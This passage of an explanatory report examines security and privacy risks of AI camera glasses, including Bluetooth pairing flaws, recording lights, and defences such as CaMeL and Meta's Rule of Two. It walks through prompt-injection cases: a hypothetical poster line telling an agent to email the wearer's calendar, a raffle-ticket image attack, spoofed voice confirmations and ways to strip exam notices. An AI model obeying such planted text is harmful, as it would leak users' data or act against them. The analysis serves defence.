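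A stranger could therefore do more to these glasses than the Ray-Ban researcher demonstrated with a phone she controlled. Biometric Update doesn't report that the testers replaced pictures or altered answers, though an attacker who controls the connection might be able to.

The HeyCyan app works with many inexpensive models, including the $89 Anko glasses sold by the Australian retailer Kmart, so one flaw in the app can affect several brands. Buyers can't tell from the name on the frame who wrote the software. Australia's privacy regulator opened an investigation into the app's developer, Shenzhen Qingcheng Future Technology, after the company failed to answer its questions. Kmart stopped selling the glasses online the same day, according to Information Age's *Kmart pulls smart glasses from site amid privacy investigation*.

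The Dutch authority found similar problems when it examined six AI camera glasses priced from under €100 to over €500. Biometric Update's *Dutch tests find smart glasses privacy safeguards fail in practice* reports that weaknesses in several of them could let someone nearby connect without permission, view recordings or operate the camera. The authority didn't name the models, so it isn't clear whether the expensive ones had these weaknesses.

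### Pairing with the right device

When two Bluetooth devices pair securely, each sends the other a public number and combines the one it receives with a secret number of its own. Both arrive at the same encryption key, and an eavesdropper who saw the two public numbers can't work out the key. But the calculation doesn't identify the other device, so a pair of glasses can set up a properly encrypted link with a stranger's phone.

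The owner therefore has to confirm the connection. Two devices with screens can each show a six-digit number for the owner to compare, but most AI glasses have no display. A manufacturer can instead make the glasses accept new connections only after the owner presses a button on them.

Fast Pair is Google's system for connecting Bluetooth accessories, such as headphones, with one tap. These accessories should refuse new pairings while they are already connected. Researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, found that 17 of the 25 Fast Pair devices they tested accepted an attacker's pairing request, according to Jacobs in *Hackers can hijack your headphones in seconds using Google Fast Pair*. The attack took less than 15 seconds, worked from about 14 metres away and could turn on built-in microphones.

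These results show how slowly repairs can reach wearables, though they don't show that any smart glasses have the same flaw. Most people never install their headphones' companion app or update the firmware, so a flawed pair may never be fixed. Glasses are probably updated more often because their AI features need the app.

### Which attacker each protection stops

| Protection | Attacker it can stop | Main gap |
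|---|---|---|
| Signed software | Someone installing altered software | Fails if the attacker can turn off the check or sign software as the manufacturer |
| Authenticated pairing | A stranger within radio range | Doesn't stop hostile code on the owner's phone |
| Encryption | Someone intercepting the wireless signal | The phone app or cloud service must decrypt the data to use it |
| Prompt updates | Someone using a flaw the manufacturer has fixed | Can't fix a flaw the manufacturer doesn't know about |
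| Recording light tied to the camera | A wearer, or hostile code, filming covertly | Bystanders may not notice or understand the light |
| Face redaction | A wearer using the assistant to identify a stranger | Leaves the rest of the picture |

The glasses should check the signature on every update, because otherwise an attacker could disguise hostile software as an update. They should also block downgrades, because old firmware can have a valid signature and a known flaw. Kumar worries that an attacker could take over a popular brand's update system and affect thousands of glasses at once.

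The first four protections don't stop a hostile sign, because nothing about its route to the model is irregular.

### Recording lights and unexpected recordings

A recording light shows people that the camera is on. If software controls the light and the camera separately, hostile code with enough privileges could use the camera and leave the light off. Wiring them together, so that the camera can't run without the light, would prevent this. Kumar wants regulators to require hardwired lights.

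A wearer can still cover or damage the recording light, so Google and Meta also use sensors that are supposed to block the camera when this happens. In July 2026, Meta announced an update for its second-generation glasses that disables the camera if someone has tampered with the light or destroyed it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses*). The glasses already blocked recording when the light was covered. But in August, Android Authority's *Meta fixes distressingly obvious smart glasses recording LED loophole* (2026) reported that they checked for this only at the start of a recording, and that Meta was releasing a fix.

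Blik op nieuws reports that most of the glasses in the Dutch tests kept filming with the light covered, which the manufacturer had said should be impossible. Simple tests by outsiders showed that this hardware safeguard didn't work as described, so manufacturers' claims about protections that are harder to test, such as encryption, deserve independent checks too.

Meta's glasses can take a picture to answer an AI question without turning on the light they use for photos and video. Meta says this is because the picture isn't saved to the wearer's gallery, according to Biometric Update. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in October that lights should also show when the glasses capture images for an AI assistant.

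The distinction will matter more if glasses record continuously. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the Financial Times reported that Meta was testing a prototype that records sound all the time and takes a photo every few seconds, and that executives had discussed leaving the light off. Such a device would also make hostile signs and voices much more likely to reach the model.

Microphones can also fail without an attacker. Some owners of Meta's glasses reported that the glasses had recorded private conversations without anyone saying the wake phrase (Arntz, 2026, *Meta glasses caught recording conversations without wake phrase*). Meta said it had fixed the fault but hasn't explained the cause or what happened to the audio. If that audio reached the assistant, the assistant could also have received spoken instructions while the wearer thought the glasses weren't listening.

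### Removing faces but leaving words

When a wearer asks Gemini about the scene, Google's glasses are designed to redact bystanders' faces before the model processes the picture, according to Pogorelec. This should make it harder to use the assistant to identify a stranger. If the redaction happens on the phone, someone who broke into the cloud service would also find no faces in those pictures. Google separately bans outside apps on Google Play from using the camera for real-time facial identification.

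Of these protections, face redaction comes closest to dealing with a hostile sign, because it changes the picture before the model processes it. But it would leave text in place, including the printed text that one attack in *Devil in the Lens* used to make models describe a person negatively. Google could blur suspicious words at the same stage, as TaCo-Guard does, but with the same risk of blurring text the wearer needs.

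## Glasses that can act, and limits on what an injected instruction can do, 2026

If hostile text reaches the model, the damage depends on what the model can do. An attacker can do more through an assistant that can send email or spend money than through one that only answers questions.

VisionClaw, the research assistant that runs on Meta's Ray-Ban glasses, can already act for its user. Its Gemini model has a single tool, called "execute", which it uses by writing a task in ordinary language, such as adding eggs to a shopping list. The phone app forwards the task to OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that runs on the user's Mac or a server. OpenClaw plans the steps and carries them out. It can send messages, operate a web browser, edit files, manage a calendar and search the user's stored memories.

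In an early demonstration, the developer Xiaoan Liu looked at an energy drink, and the system put one in his Amazon cart. Gizmodo's *Please Don't Hack Your Ray-Ban Smart Glasses to Buy Things for You* called this impressive but advised readers not to copy it, because OpenClaw can access passwords, browser history and every file on a computer. The warning was about OpenClaw's access in general, and Gizmodo didn't report an attack through the glasses.

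### What people did with VisionClaw

Liu and colleagues tested VisionClaw on 12 people in a laboratory. Each person did four tasks with VisionClaw, with OpenClaw on a phone, and with glasses that could answer questions but not act. The tasks were turning a receipt into a note, drafting an email to a printed paper's author, looking up a book on Amazon and controlling a smart light bulb. On average, VisionClaw was 13% faster than the phone agent and 37% faster than the glasses that couldn't act. The 13% is weak evidence of an advantage, because the difference from the phone agent wasn't statistically significant on any single task and the phone agent was faster with the light bulb.

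VisionClaw completed 85.4% of the tasks correctly, compared with 97.9% when people used the question-answering glasses and did the final steps themselves. That difference wasn't significant either, but the failures matter for security because they happened without an attack, and a wearer used to such mistakes might dismiss a real attack as another one. The tasks also stopped before anything hard to undo, since the email stayed a draft and nobody bought the book.

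Four of the researchers then used VisionClaw in their daily lives in February and March 2026 and logged 555 spoken requests over 25.8 hours. The examples in the third column come from that study, and those in the last column are hypothetical.

| Kind of request | Share | What the users did | What a hostile sign might try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | 30% | Asked what a queue was for | Give a false answer |
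| Shop | 19% | Added a product to an Amazon cart | Substitute another product |
| Save | 16% | Stored details from a hotel's welcome sheet | Plant false information |
| Communicate | 14% | Archived email and posted to Slack | Send a message in the wearer's name |
| Recall | 12% | Looked up a flight confirmation number | Reveal stored information |
| Control | 9% | Turned off the lights | Operate a different device |

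Liu and colleagues report no attacks, and they discuss risks to privacy, not prompt injection. They worried less about their own data than about bystanders, who might object more to an AI that can identify and search for them than to a camera that only records.

The logs give some idea of an attacker's opportunities. The camera was involved in 39% of the requests. A request triggered 3.2 tool executions on average, and one triggered 27. About a third of the executions were shell commands, which can do almost anything the user's account allows on a computer.

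Stored memory could also make an attack last longer. One user had loaded years of Google, Facebook and ChatGPT logs into the system's memory. If the agent saved a hostile notice there too, an unrelated question could retrieve it weeks after the wearer walked past it.

### One poster, two instructions

Participants in the laboratory study practised by creating a calendar event from a printed poster. Suppose a concert poster also carries an instruction in small print for AI assistants to email the reader's calendar to a specified address. The wearer looks at the poster and asks VisionClaw to add the concert to their calendar.

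The small line could first turn into a tool call when Gemini reads the poster and writes the task for OpenClaw. If Gemini mistakes the line for part of the request, it will ask OpenClaw to create the event and send the email. OpenClaw can't tell that half of the task came from a poster, because it all arrives as one piece of text from an app with a valid access token. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns of the same gap in business software, where a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone authorised.

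Gemini could also copy all the poster's text into the task as details of the event. OpenClaw's model would then read the injected instruction and might follow it. If it didn't, the instruction could still end up in the event's description, where the agent would read it again the next time the wearer asked about their plans.

Nobody has demonstrated this attack on VisionClaw. But its design is public, so it's possible to work out where each defence would intervene.

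| Where | Defence | Effect on the small line | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Gemini | Text filter, such as TaCo-Guard | Blurs it | The filter may score the wording as harmless |
| Inside the models | Training against injection | Makes them less likely to obey it | They may still obey it occasionally |
| Between Gemini and OpenClaw | A calendar tool that accepts only a title, time and place | Leaves no way to request an email | The event details may be false |
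| Before any model reads the poster | A plan based only on the wearer's request | Can't add a step to the plan | The event details may be false |
| Before the email leaves | A check on where the data came from | Blocks private data from going to the poster's address | The rules may not cover every case |
| Before the email leaves | Confirmation by the wearer | Lets the wearer refuse | The wearer may approve out of habit |

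### A raffle ticket and an inbox

*Indirect Prompt Injection via Vision Channel* (elvec1o, 2026), a self-published report from April, describes a similar attack on Meta AI's website, though not on glasses. The attack used an uploaded picture of a fake raffle ticket. Bold text on the ticket told the user to upload it and type a short phrase. A faint line below was worded as if the user wanted help finding a message in their inbox. Meta AI responded by discussing the prize and offering to connect to the user's Gmail or Outlook account.

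According to elvec1o, Meta AI blocked an earlier version that claimed to authorise the connection, but showed no warning when the text was phrased as a request for help. Nasr and colleagues got past other text detectors with similarly harmless-sounding wording.

This is weak evidence because it is one person's account, without outside confirmation or a success rate. elvec1o describes no test of the same ticket without the faint line, and the prize announcement alone might have led Meta AI to suggest searching the inbox. The explanation that Meta AI trusts text from a picture as much as typed text is a guess, because elvec1o could observe the system only from outside. elvec1o doesn't mention contacting Meta or receiving a response from the company.

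Even if every detail of the report is right, the harm would also be limited. The user has to upload the picture, type the phrase and click "Connect", which gives Meta AI access to the inbox. The attacker would need a further attack to gain anything. The report is most useful as an example of text in a picture leading an assistant to ask for a permission, which the user then grants for the wrong reason.

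### Giving the agent less power

Least privilege is the old security principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. An agent that adds concerts to a calendar needs permission to write to that calendar, but not to send email or run shell commands. Progent, one of the systems that *CARI* (2026) reviews, lets developers program such limits on an agent's tools.

Restricting an assistant's tools makes it less capable. Shell commands and browser automation made up 63% of VisionClaw's tool executions, so removing both would have disrupted much of what its users did. Permissions are also coarse. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an agent allowed to send email can still send private data in an email that looks plausible.

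Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) looks at combinations of powers instead. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

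An agent that needs all three properties shouldn't act without a person's approval or another reliable check. The reasoning is that an attack needs a complete path from the hostile text to the private data and then out to the attacker, and removing any one property breaks that path.

Camera glasses have property A almost whenever the camera is on, because strangers write most of the text in view. VisionClaw has all three properties. Even the calendar request has all three if the agent can read the wearer's existing appointments. If the calendar tool could add events but not read them, the request would no longer have B, and the agent could act on the poster without asking for approval.

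If the wearer also wants to know whether they are free that evening, the app could check in a fresh session that receives only the date of the concert. The date also comes from the poster, but an attacker can't do much with it as long as the software rejects anything in that field that isn't a date.

The rule could complicate Meta's own plan to bring its Muse assistant to its glasses. If Muse had both the wearer's private data and a view of the street, it would need supervision to send emails or make purchases. Meta concedes that the rule will be hard to apply to some popular uses, such as background tasks, where stopping to ask a person is disruptive or ineffective.

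### Planning before anyone reads the poster

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, allows all three properties but controls how data moves between them. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in 2025, building on the software developer Simon Willison's idea of splitting an agent into two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how the parts work together. For the concert poster, the process would look roughly like this:

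1. A planning model receives the wearer's request but not the poster. It writes a short program that extracts the event's title, time and place from the picture and then creates a calendar entry.
2. A quarantined model, which can't call any tools, reads the poster and returns the three values.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and puts the values into the calendar.

The small line on the poster may corrupt one of the program's values, but it can't make the program send an email, because the program has no step for sending one.

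Some requests do need an email, though. Suppose the wearer asks the agent to write to the concert's organiser, at the address on the poster, with a list of evenings when they are free. To handle such cases, CaMeL labels every value with its sources $S$ and its permitted readers $R$. When the program combines values $a$ and $b$ into a message $c$, the labels combine as well:

$$S(c) = S(a) \cup S(b), \qquad R(c) = R(a) \cap R(b)$$

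The message has the sources of both values, but only people allowed to read both values may read it. Anyone may read the poster, but only the wearer may read the calendar, so only the wearer may read the message. A policy that checks readers would therefore block the email until the wearer approved it, even though the wearer had asked for it. This causes some of the inconvenience.

Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness vary. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that it completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test for agents, compared with 84% for an undefended system. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss as comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at writing code. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports worse results from a rerun of CaMeL. With the policy checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model.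 Turning the checks on blocked every attack, but CaMeL's ability to complete ordinary tasks collapsed. The loss probably depends heavily on the policies and the planning model. *The LLMbda Calculus* also reports near-perfect security with no loss of usefulness for another design, RANDORI.

CaMeL's protection also depends on its rules. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested it against attacks that supply false data instead of instructions, for example by imitating the markers that separate one piece of data from the next. These attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time without a defence. Separating the two models cut this to 25.0%, adding ordinary data tracking cut it to 23.1%, and a strict version cut it to zero.

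The strict version also tracks implicit flows, in which untrusted data influences a decision without being copied. In one of VisionClaw's examples, the wearer asks it to check a product's reviews and add the product to the cart if they look good. This is an implicit flow because strangers' reviews determine whether the agent acts. A strict policy would have to forbid this, ask the wearer or make an exception. According to the paper, complete policies are much harder to write for real systems than for a test.

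CaMeL assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, but VisionClaw has no separate channel for the wearer's voice. If a bystander's words reach the planning model, they can change the plan, and the labels on the poster's text won't prevent this. Glasses would need some way to verify who is speaking before they could rely on CaMeL.

Sometimes a wearer deliberately asks the glasses to follow written instructions, for example by looking at a notice and telling them to do whatever it requires. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes a test of a similar request, in which the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that turned each instruction in the file into a tool call, which allowed an attack to succeed when the policy checks were off. Data labels can prevent some of the harmful results, but they can't show which of the notice's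 instructions the wearer would have wanted the glasses to follow.

### Saying yes without a screen

Most of these defences eventually require the wearer to approve an action. A phone app can show an email's recipient and text above a button, but glasses without a display have to read them aloud. At 150 words a minute, a 100-word email takes 40 seconds. VisionClaw's users produced their email drafts only about 25 seconds faster than users of the phone agent, so listening to a draft that long would take more time than they saved.

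A summary is quicker, but an attacker may be able to influence it. If the model that read the poster also writes the confirmation question, the question might mention the concert and leave out the email. Ordinary software should instead build the question from the actual tool call, including the recipient's address.

A bystander can also fake the wearer's confirmation by saying "yes", a word so short that speaker verification has very little speech to analyse. CADV, the defence that looks for a second voice, ignores very short utterances, so it might miss a stranger's "yes". The glasses might also take a "yes" the wearer says to a friend as approval. An attacker could imitate the assistant's voice and ask a harmless question, so that the wearer's reply approves something else. These attacks are hypothetical, and nobody seems to have measured how well they would work on glasses. Asking the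 wearer to repeat the recipient's name would make most of them harder.

Habit may be the bigger problem with asking users to confirm each action. VisionClaw's users made about ten requests a day, which led to about 32 tool executions. Anyone who had to approve all 32 would soon stop listening to the questions. Meta lists blind confirmation among the ways a system can fail even when it follows the Rule of Two.

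It makes more sense to ask the wearer to confirm only actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and messages to other people. VisionClaw's users did much the same on their own. They were happy to delegate minor tasks by voice, but checked purchases and emails to important contacts on a screen. Checking on a screen gives up some of the convenience of glasses, but a nearby voice can't fake the approval. A tap on the frame would also resist fake voices, but it wouldn't show the wearer what they are approving.

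Wearers also need to know what the agent has already done. VisionClaw's users often couldn't tell whether a task was still running or had failed silently, and an unwanted action could go unnoticed in the same way. If the phone listed the agent's recent actions, wearers could at least discover an unwanted one afterwards.

### How often current models obey

Developers are also training their models to resist injected instructions, with clear progress in 2026. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reproduces a comparison of current models in which the attacker had up to 15 attempts:

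| Model | Developer | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

The security firm Gray Swan designed the test, but Anthropic published the comparison, and a rival might have chosen a different comparison. The result for Muse Spark is the most relevant to glasses, because that model runs Meta's Muse assistant. That result doesn't reflect any other protections Meta may add to the finished product.

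A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded in 20.0% of cases. If the attempts were independent, the second figure would be about 38%. The measured figure is evidently lower because some situations are much harder to attack than others, which limits how much repeated attempts help.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it covers. It also warns that the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

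These tests are weak evidence about glasses. One of Anthropic's system cards has categories for coding, computer use and browser use, but none for speech or camera pictures. Computer-use agents usually work from screenshots, so some of the hostile text probably reached the model as an image, but a sharp screenshot is easier to read than a sign seen by someone walking past. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks through connectors, which link the model to outside services.

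Results from one setting can be a poor guide to another. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a graphical interface, an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with Anthropic's extra safeguards. That model dates from February, and its successors are better, but moving to a camera and microphone on a busy street is a bigger change than moving from code to a graphical interface. The success of the *Repeat-After-Me* image attack on recent commercial models is another reason not to assume that good results carry over.

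The case for relying on training is stronger than it was a year ago. The attack success rate on the Gray Swan test fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. The improvement in the browser is small, because Opus 4.8 had already reached 0.5% with safeguards on, but a rate that low would deter many attackers. Training also leaves the assistant's abilities intact, without requiring a policy for every situation or interrupting the wearer with questions.

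Willison (2026) accepts that training makes these attacks much harder. He still advises against using a model where an injection could cause irreversible damage, even after 6,000 failed attempts to attack one. A rough calculation supports his caution. If every attempt had the same chance of success $p$, the largest value reasonably compatible with 6,000 failures would satisfy

$$(1-p)^{6000} = 0.05$$

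which gives a $p$ of about 0.05%. A poster that 10,000 wearers asked about could then succeed against five of them. A cleverer attacker could do better, because the 6,000 failures show only how the model responds to the kinds of attack that people tried. Schneier takes a similar view, that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general even though developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

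For payments, messages and door locks, it therefore seems safer to rely mainly on restricting what the model can do, with training as a second layer. A calendar tool with no email function can't send an email, however persuasive the poster is. But restricting actions doesn't prevent false answers. Meta treats misinformation in an agent's reply as one of the less serious results of prompt injection and leaves it outside the Rule of Two. That may be reasonable for an email assistant, but a sign could make the glasses tell a blind wearer that the path ahead is flat when it leads to stairs. The wearer may then fall, even though the model hasn't used a tool or revealed any private data.

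## Using the same attacks to protect exam papers and bystanders, 2026

In most attacks on AI glasses, the wearer is the victim. In an exam, the wearer may be cheating, and the exam board wants the assistant to refuse to answer. Similarly, a passer-by may not want a stranger's glasses to identify them. Like an attacker with a printer, the exam board and the passer-by control part of the scene but not the glasses or the model.

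### Glasses in the exam room

Liu (2026), in *AI glasses are aiding cheating in exams. Test-obsessed Asia is ground zero*, describes a trial at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology in which AI glasses sent the questions from an undergraduate engineering exam to a language model and displayed its answers on the lenses. The score would have ranked in the top five of a class of more than 100.

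Real cases followed in 2026. In May, invigilators in South Korea caught two people wearing smart glasses in English tests. In Taiwan, a medical school applicant stared oddly at the paper, and an inspection found that their glasses frame was giving off heat. The University of Auckland disciplined a student for taking AI glasses into a test, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026).

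IBTimes Australia's *South Korean Man in His 20s Caught Cheating on National Exam* describes two cases from technical exams. Police said one candidate handed in a phone but hid a second, which ran the AI app for his glasses. An invigilator noticed him touching the frame after he had used the glasses on one or two questions. The other case led to South Korea's first criminal prosecution over AI glasses in an exam. The accused reportedly told investigators he had written the app himself.

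South Korea's university entrance exam, the CSAT, took place on 19 November. The education ministry had promised to inspect every candidate's glasses (The Straits Times, *South Korea to inspect glasses worn by exam candidates*). *AI smart glasses test Korea's ability to prevent CSAT cheating* (Jung, 2026) reports that the ministry planned one specialist inspector for each of 1,312 sites but no radio detectors. Afterwards the ministry counted 111 alleged cases involving electronic devices, including 54 it found after sending disaster alerts to phones nationwide (The Korea Times, *Over 110 caught with illegal electronic devices during CSAT*, 2026). Only five of the 111 involved candidates using smart devices, and one of those five was wearing AI glasses, according to The Standard's *S Korea detects 98 violations in national college exam*. The number of candidates who escaped notice is unknown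 from these figures.

Inspecting glasses also doesn't detect other cameras. A candidate in South Korea's tax accountant exam admitted using a miniature camera, an AI tool and a smartphone. An exam paper that could stop a model from answering would work wherever the camera was.

### Light, texture and a written notice

*SEOYUN* (Kwon, 2026) proposes three ways to make a photograph of an exam paper less useful. The aim is the opposite of a jailbreak's, because the exam board wants the model to refuse a question it would normally answer.

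The optical layer uses flickering light or fine printed texture to spoil the picture. Many cameras read their sensor one row at a time, so a flickering lamp leaves light and dark bands across the image. But each row also gathers light for an exposure time $t_e$, which averages out some of the flicker. For a smooth flicker of frequency $f$, the bands keep this fraction of their contrast:

$$\left|\frac{\sin(\pi f t_e)}{\pi f t_e}\right|$$

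At 1,000 flickers a second, an exposure of half a millisecond keeps 64% of the contrast, while one of 10 milliseconds or more keeps at most about 3%. Making the flicker faster so that people notice it less therefore tends to make it less effective. Kwon recommends no particular lighting, because flicker can affect people's health.

The encoder layer is a faint computed pattern behind the text, meant to disrupt the VLM's image encoder. A program would optimise it over many simulated prints and photographs, much as Athalye and colleagues optimised their turtle. Degrading the picture might help, since Urbanski and Peters found in *L(V)LMs Compromising the Integrity of in-Person Exams* that models did worse on standardised exam questions as image quality fell. The difficulty is doing this without making the exam paper harder for candidates to read.

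The third layer is a written request that AI systems not supply answers. Kwon plans to compare placing it in the margin, after the question and among the answer options. A separate digital test would use a request that models normally refuse, but Kwon rules out using such a request on real exam papers.

Kwon has prepared 88 candidate questions and a test plan for SEOYUN, but reports no measurements on models, glasses or people. The smallest version of the plan uses each question in 13 forms, so a single run needs 1,144 replies from each model.

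### A refusal that contains the answer

A model can say that it won't help with an exam and then explain why option 3 is correct. It can also refuse the request in the notice and answer the exam question as usual. Kwon therefore proposes measuring how often the correct answer leaks out:

$$\text{ALR}_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{j=1}^{N_c} L_j$$

ALR is the answer-leakage rate, $N_c$ is the number of scored replies to version $c$ of the page, and $L_j$ is 1 if reply $j$ conveys the correct answer, even if it also includes a refusal. A notice that raised the refusal rate from 0% to 80% but left leakage at 90% would not have protected the exam.

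Results on a protected page have to be compared with results for the same question on a clean page, because models get some questions wrong anyway. On a question with five options, random guessing gives a leakage rate of 20%. A candidate may also try several times, so Kwon would count the questions that leak at least once within a fixed number of attempts.

A test that places a notice among the answer options needs an extra control, because adding any sixth option might confuse a model. Testing a harmless dummy option in its place would show how much of the effect comes from the notice's wording. If a model discards the notice, its chance of guessing correctly stays at one in five, since the original five options remain.

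### Cropping and copying out the question

Suppose $x$ is the clean question, $m(x)$ is the same question with a notice, and $g$ is some processing that the candidate applies before passing the question to the model. If $g(m(x))$ gives the model the same information as $x$, the model will answer as well as it would have without the notice, however the notice is worded.

If the notice is in the margin, $g$ can be a crop. Cropping doesn't remove a notice placed among the answer options, but an app can use OCR to copy out the question without the notice. Someone who writes their own app could automate either step. A notice would probably work best, if it works at all, against people who point an ordinary assistant at the page and haven't prepared for a notice.

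An exam board might hope to hide the notice by printing it too small for candidates to see but large enough for the camera. Kwon's calculation suggests that this won't work. At a reading distance $d$ of 350 mm, an eye that can resolve one arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree) sees detail down to

$$s_{\text{eye}} = d\tan(1') \approx 0.102 \text{ mm}$$

For a simple camera with a horizontal field of view $\theta$ of 100 degrees and $N = 4{,}032$ pixels across, each pixel covers

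$$s_{\text{cam}} = \frac{2d\tan(\theta/2)}{N} \approx 0.207 \text{ mm}$$

Shrinking the picture to 1,536 pixels across, as software might before passing it to a model, raises this to 0.543 mm. The camera's detail is therefore about twice as coarse as the eye's, and the shrunken picture's is more than five times as coarse as the eye's. Under these assumptions, the camera can't resolve text that is too small for the candidate to see.

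Judging by the same numbers, the shrunken picture may also be too coarse for a cheat to use. In the Cisco tests, attacks using text in pictures levelled off at a font size of about 10 pixels. In the shrunken picture, that is 5.4 mm on the page, or roughly 15-point type, which is larger than most exam print. To read the exam, the glasses would probably have to send the full-size picture or a close crop, and a close crop might leave out the notice.

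These are calculations for an idealised camera, not measurements of any glasses. Zoom, contrast and a shorter distance would change the result. People also overlook things they can see, which is why *Devil in the Lens* tried fluorescent ink and foreign languages. But a candidate who knows about the notice can look for it.

### Refusals measured on image files

Computed patterns have produced high refusal rates on image files. In *Refusing Safe Prompts for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2024) developed a method called MLLM-Refusal. They had in mind a company that sabotages a rival by posting altered pictures online, so that the rival's model refuses harmless questions about the pictures. In *Leave My Images Alone*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned the method into ImageProtector, a privacy tool for people who want to stop models from analysing photos they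 post.

Both methods look for a small change $\delta$ to a picture $x$ that makes a refusal $R$ as likely as possible, averaged over a set of models $\mathcal{M}$ and sample questions $Q$:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|\,|Q|}\sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}}\sum_{q \in Q} p_M(R \mid x+\delta,\, q) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \tfrac{8}{255}$$

The limit means that no colour value changes by more than about 3% of its range. These are the average refusal rates for ImageProtector over four sets of 100 pictures, depending on how much its user knew about the questions:

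| Model | Exact question known | Similar questions known | Only general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 89% | 93% | 93% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 94% | 93% | 87% |
| InstructBLIP | 93% | 90% | 81% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 100% | 89% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 98% | 92% | 82% |

The two papers aren't independent evidence because they give the same figures for LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4, Qwen-VL-Chat and InstructBLIP. The 2026 paper's new results are mainly those for the other two models.

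In the 2024 paper, GPT-4 classified replies as refusals if they contained words such as "sorry" or "unfortunately", so an apology followed by the right answer would count as a successful attack. This seems to have happened rarely, at least with LLaVA-1.5, whose accuracy on one set of everyday questions fell from 92% to between 3% and 4%.

The larger problem is that the pattern barely affects models it wasn't computed for. In a test with only ten pictures, one pattern computed for three models produced refusal rates of 80% to 90% on those three and 0% on a fourth. This limitation suited the original purpose, because a company wouldn't want to sabotage its own model. It is a serious weakness for an exam board, because the candidate chooses the model and commercial developers keep their models' parameters secret.

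A cheat could also remove most of the protection by adding random noise to the picture, which cut LLaVA-1.5's refusal rate from above 90% to nearly zero. Shao and colleagues point out that the noise also lowers the model's accuracy on clean pictures from 92% to about 80%, but that would still be good enough for many candidates. The protective pattern also might not survive being printed and photographed, and both papers tested it only on digital files.

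### Avoiding recognition is not avoiding recording

ImageProtector doesn't protect a bystander from someone else's glasses, because the picture's owner has to alter the file before sharing it, and a bystander can alter only their own appearance.

Clothing with a computed pattern can make software fail to detect a person. In physical tests, a printed camouflage called *AdvTiles* (2026) evaded a person detector more than 90% of the time from most angles. But the camera still records the wearer, so anyone who watches the video can see them. A VLM might also describe a person that a simpler detector misses.

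Covering the face has a similar limit. *MIRAGE* (2026) points out that software can recognise people by their clothes, body shape and walk, and it recommends that glasses hide the whole person in the picture. The glasses have to support this, and it works best if it happens before the picture leaves the device.

*Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) reports a 16-person evaluation of one masking system. The system protected 98.14% of bystanders and left 96.27% of the people the wearer was interacting with visible to the software. Someone moving fast could move out from behind their mask before the next update. The survey also covers BystandARIA, in which bystanders carry LEDs that signal to the camera system.

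Nearby Glasses, a free phone app that alerts bystanders when Meta's glasses are nearby, has more than 100,000 downloads, according to Hong (2026), in *People are going to extreme lengths to stop themselves from being filmed*. Its developer calls the approach imperfect. An alert doesn't stop the camera, but it gives people a chance to leave or object, even when they can't see the recording light.

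Hong also reports a popular theory that singing Disney songs will get a video taken down for breach of copyright. A lawyer told Hong that this isn't effective protection because the person singing doesn't own the copyright. Even a successful takedown would come after the person had been recorded.

### Protective signs are injections too

An exam notice is a physical prompt injection with a good purpose. The exam board wants the AI to refuse to help, which is much the same aim as that of the refusal attack in *Devil in the Lens*.

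Defences against hostile signs would therefore weaken the notice. TaCo-Guard might blur it, and a model trained to ignore instructions in outside data would probably answer the question anyway. Kwon accepts that better filtering could defeat the written layer while making the model safer in other ways. Glasses makers have good reason to choose filtering, because their customers face hostile signs in far more places than exam rooms.

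A developer could try to teach the model which notices to follow. The judge that Chang and colleagues added to their models did something like this with copyright notices and wet-paint warnings. But a model that followed any convincing exam notice would also follow one that a stranger had taped to a bus timetable, and a blind wearer could then get no help with the timetable.

The model can't rely on the exam questions themselves either. A student practising at home with last year's paper is doing nothing wrong, but their photo of it may look almost the same as one taken during a live exam.

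### A marker that providers check

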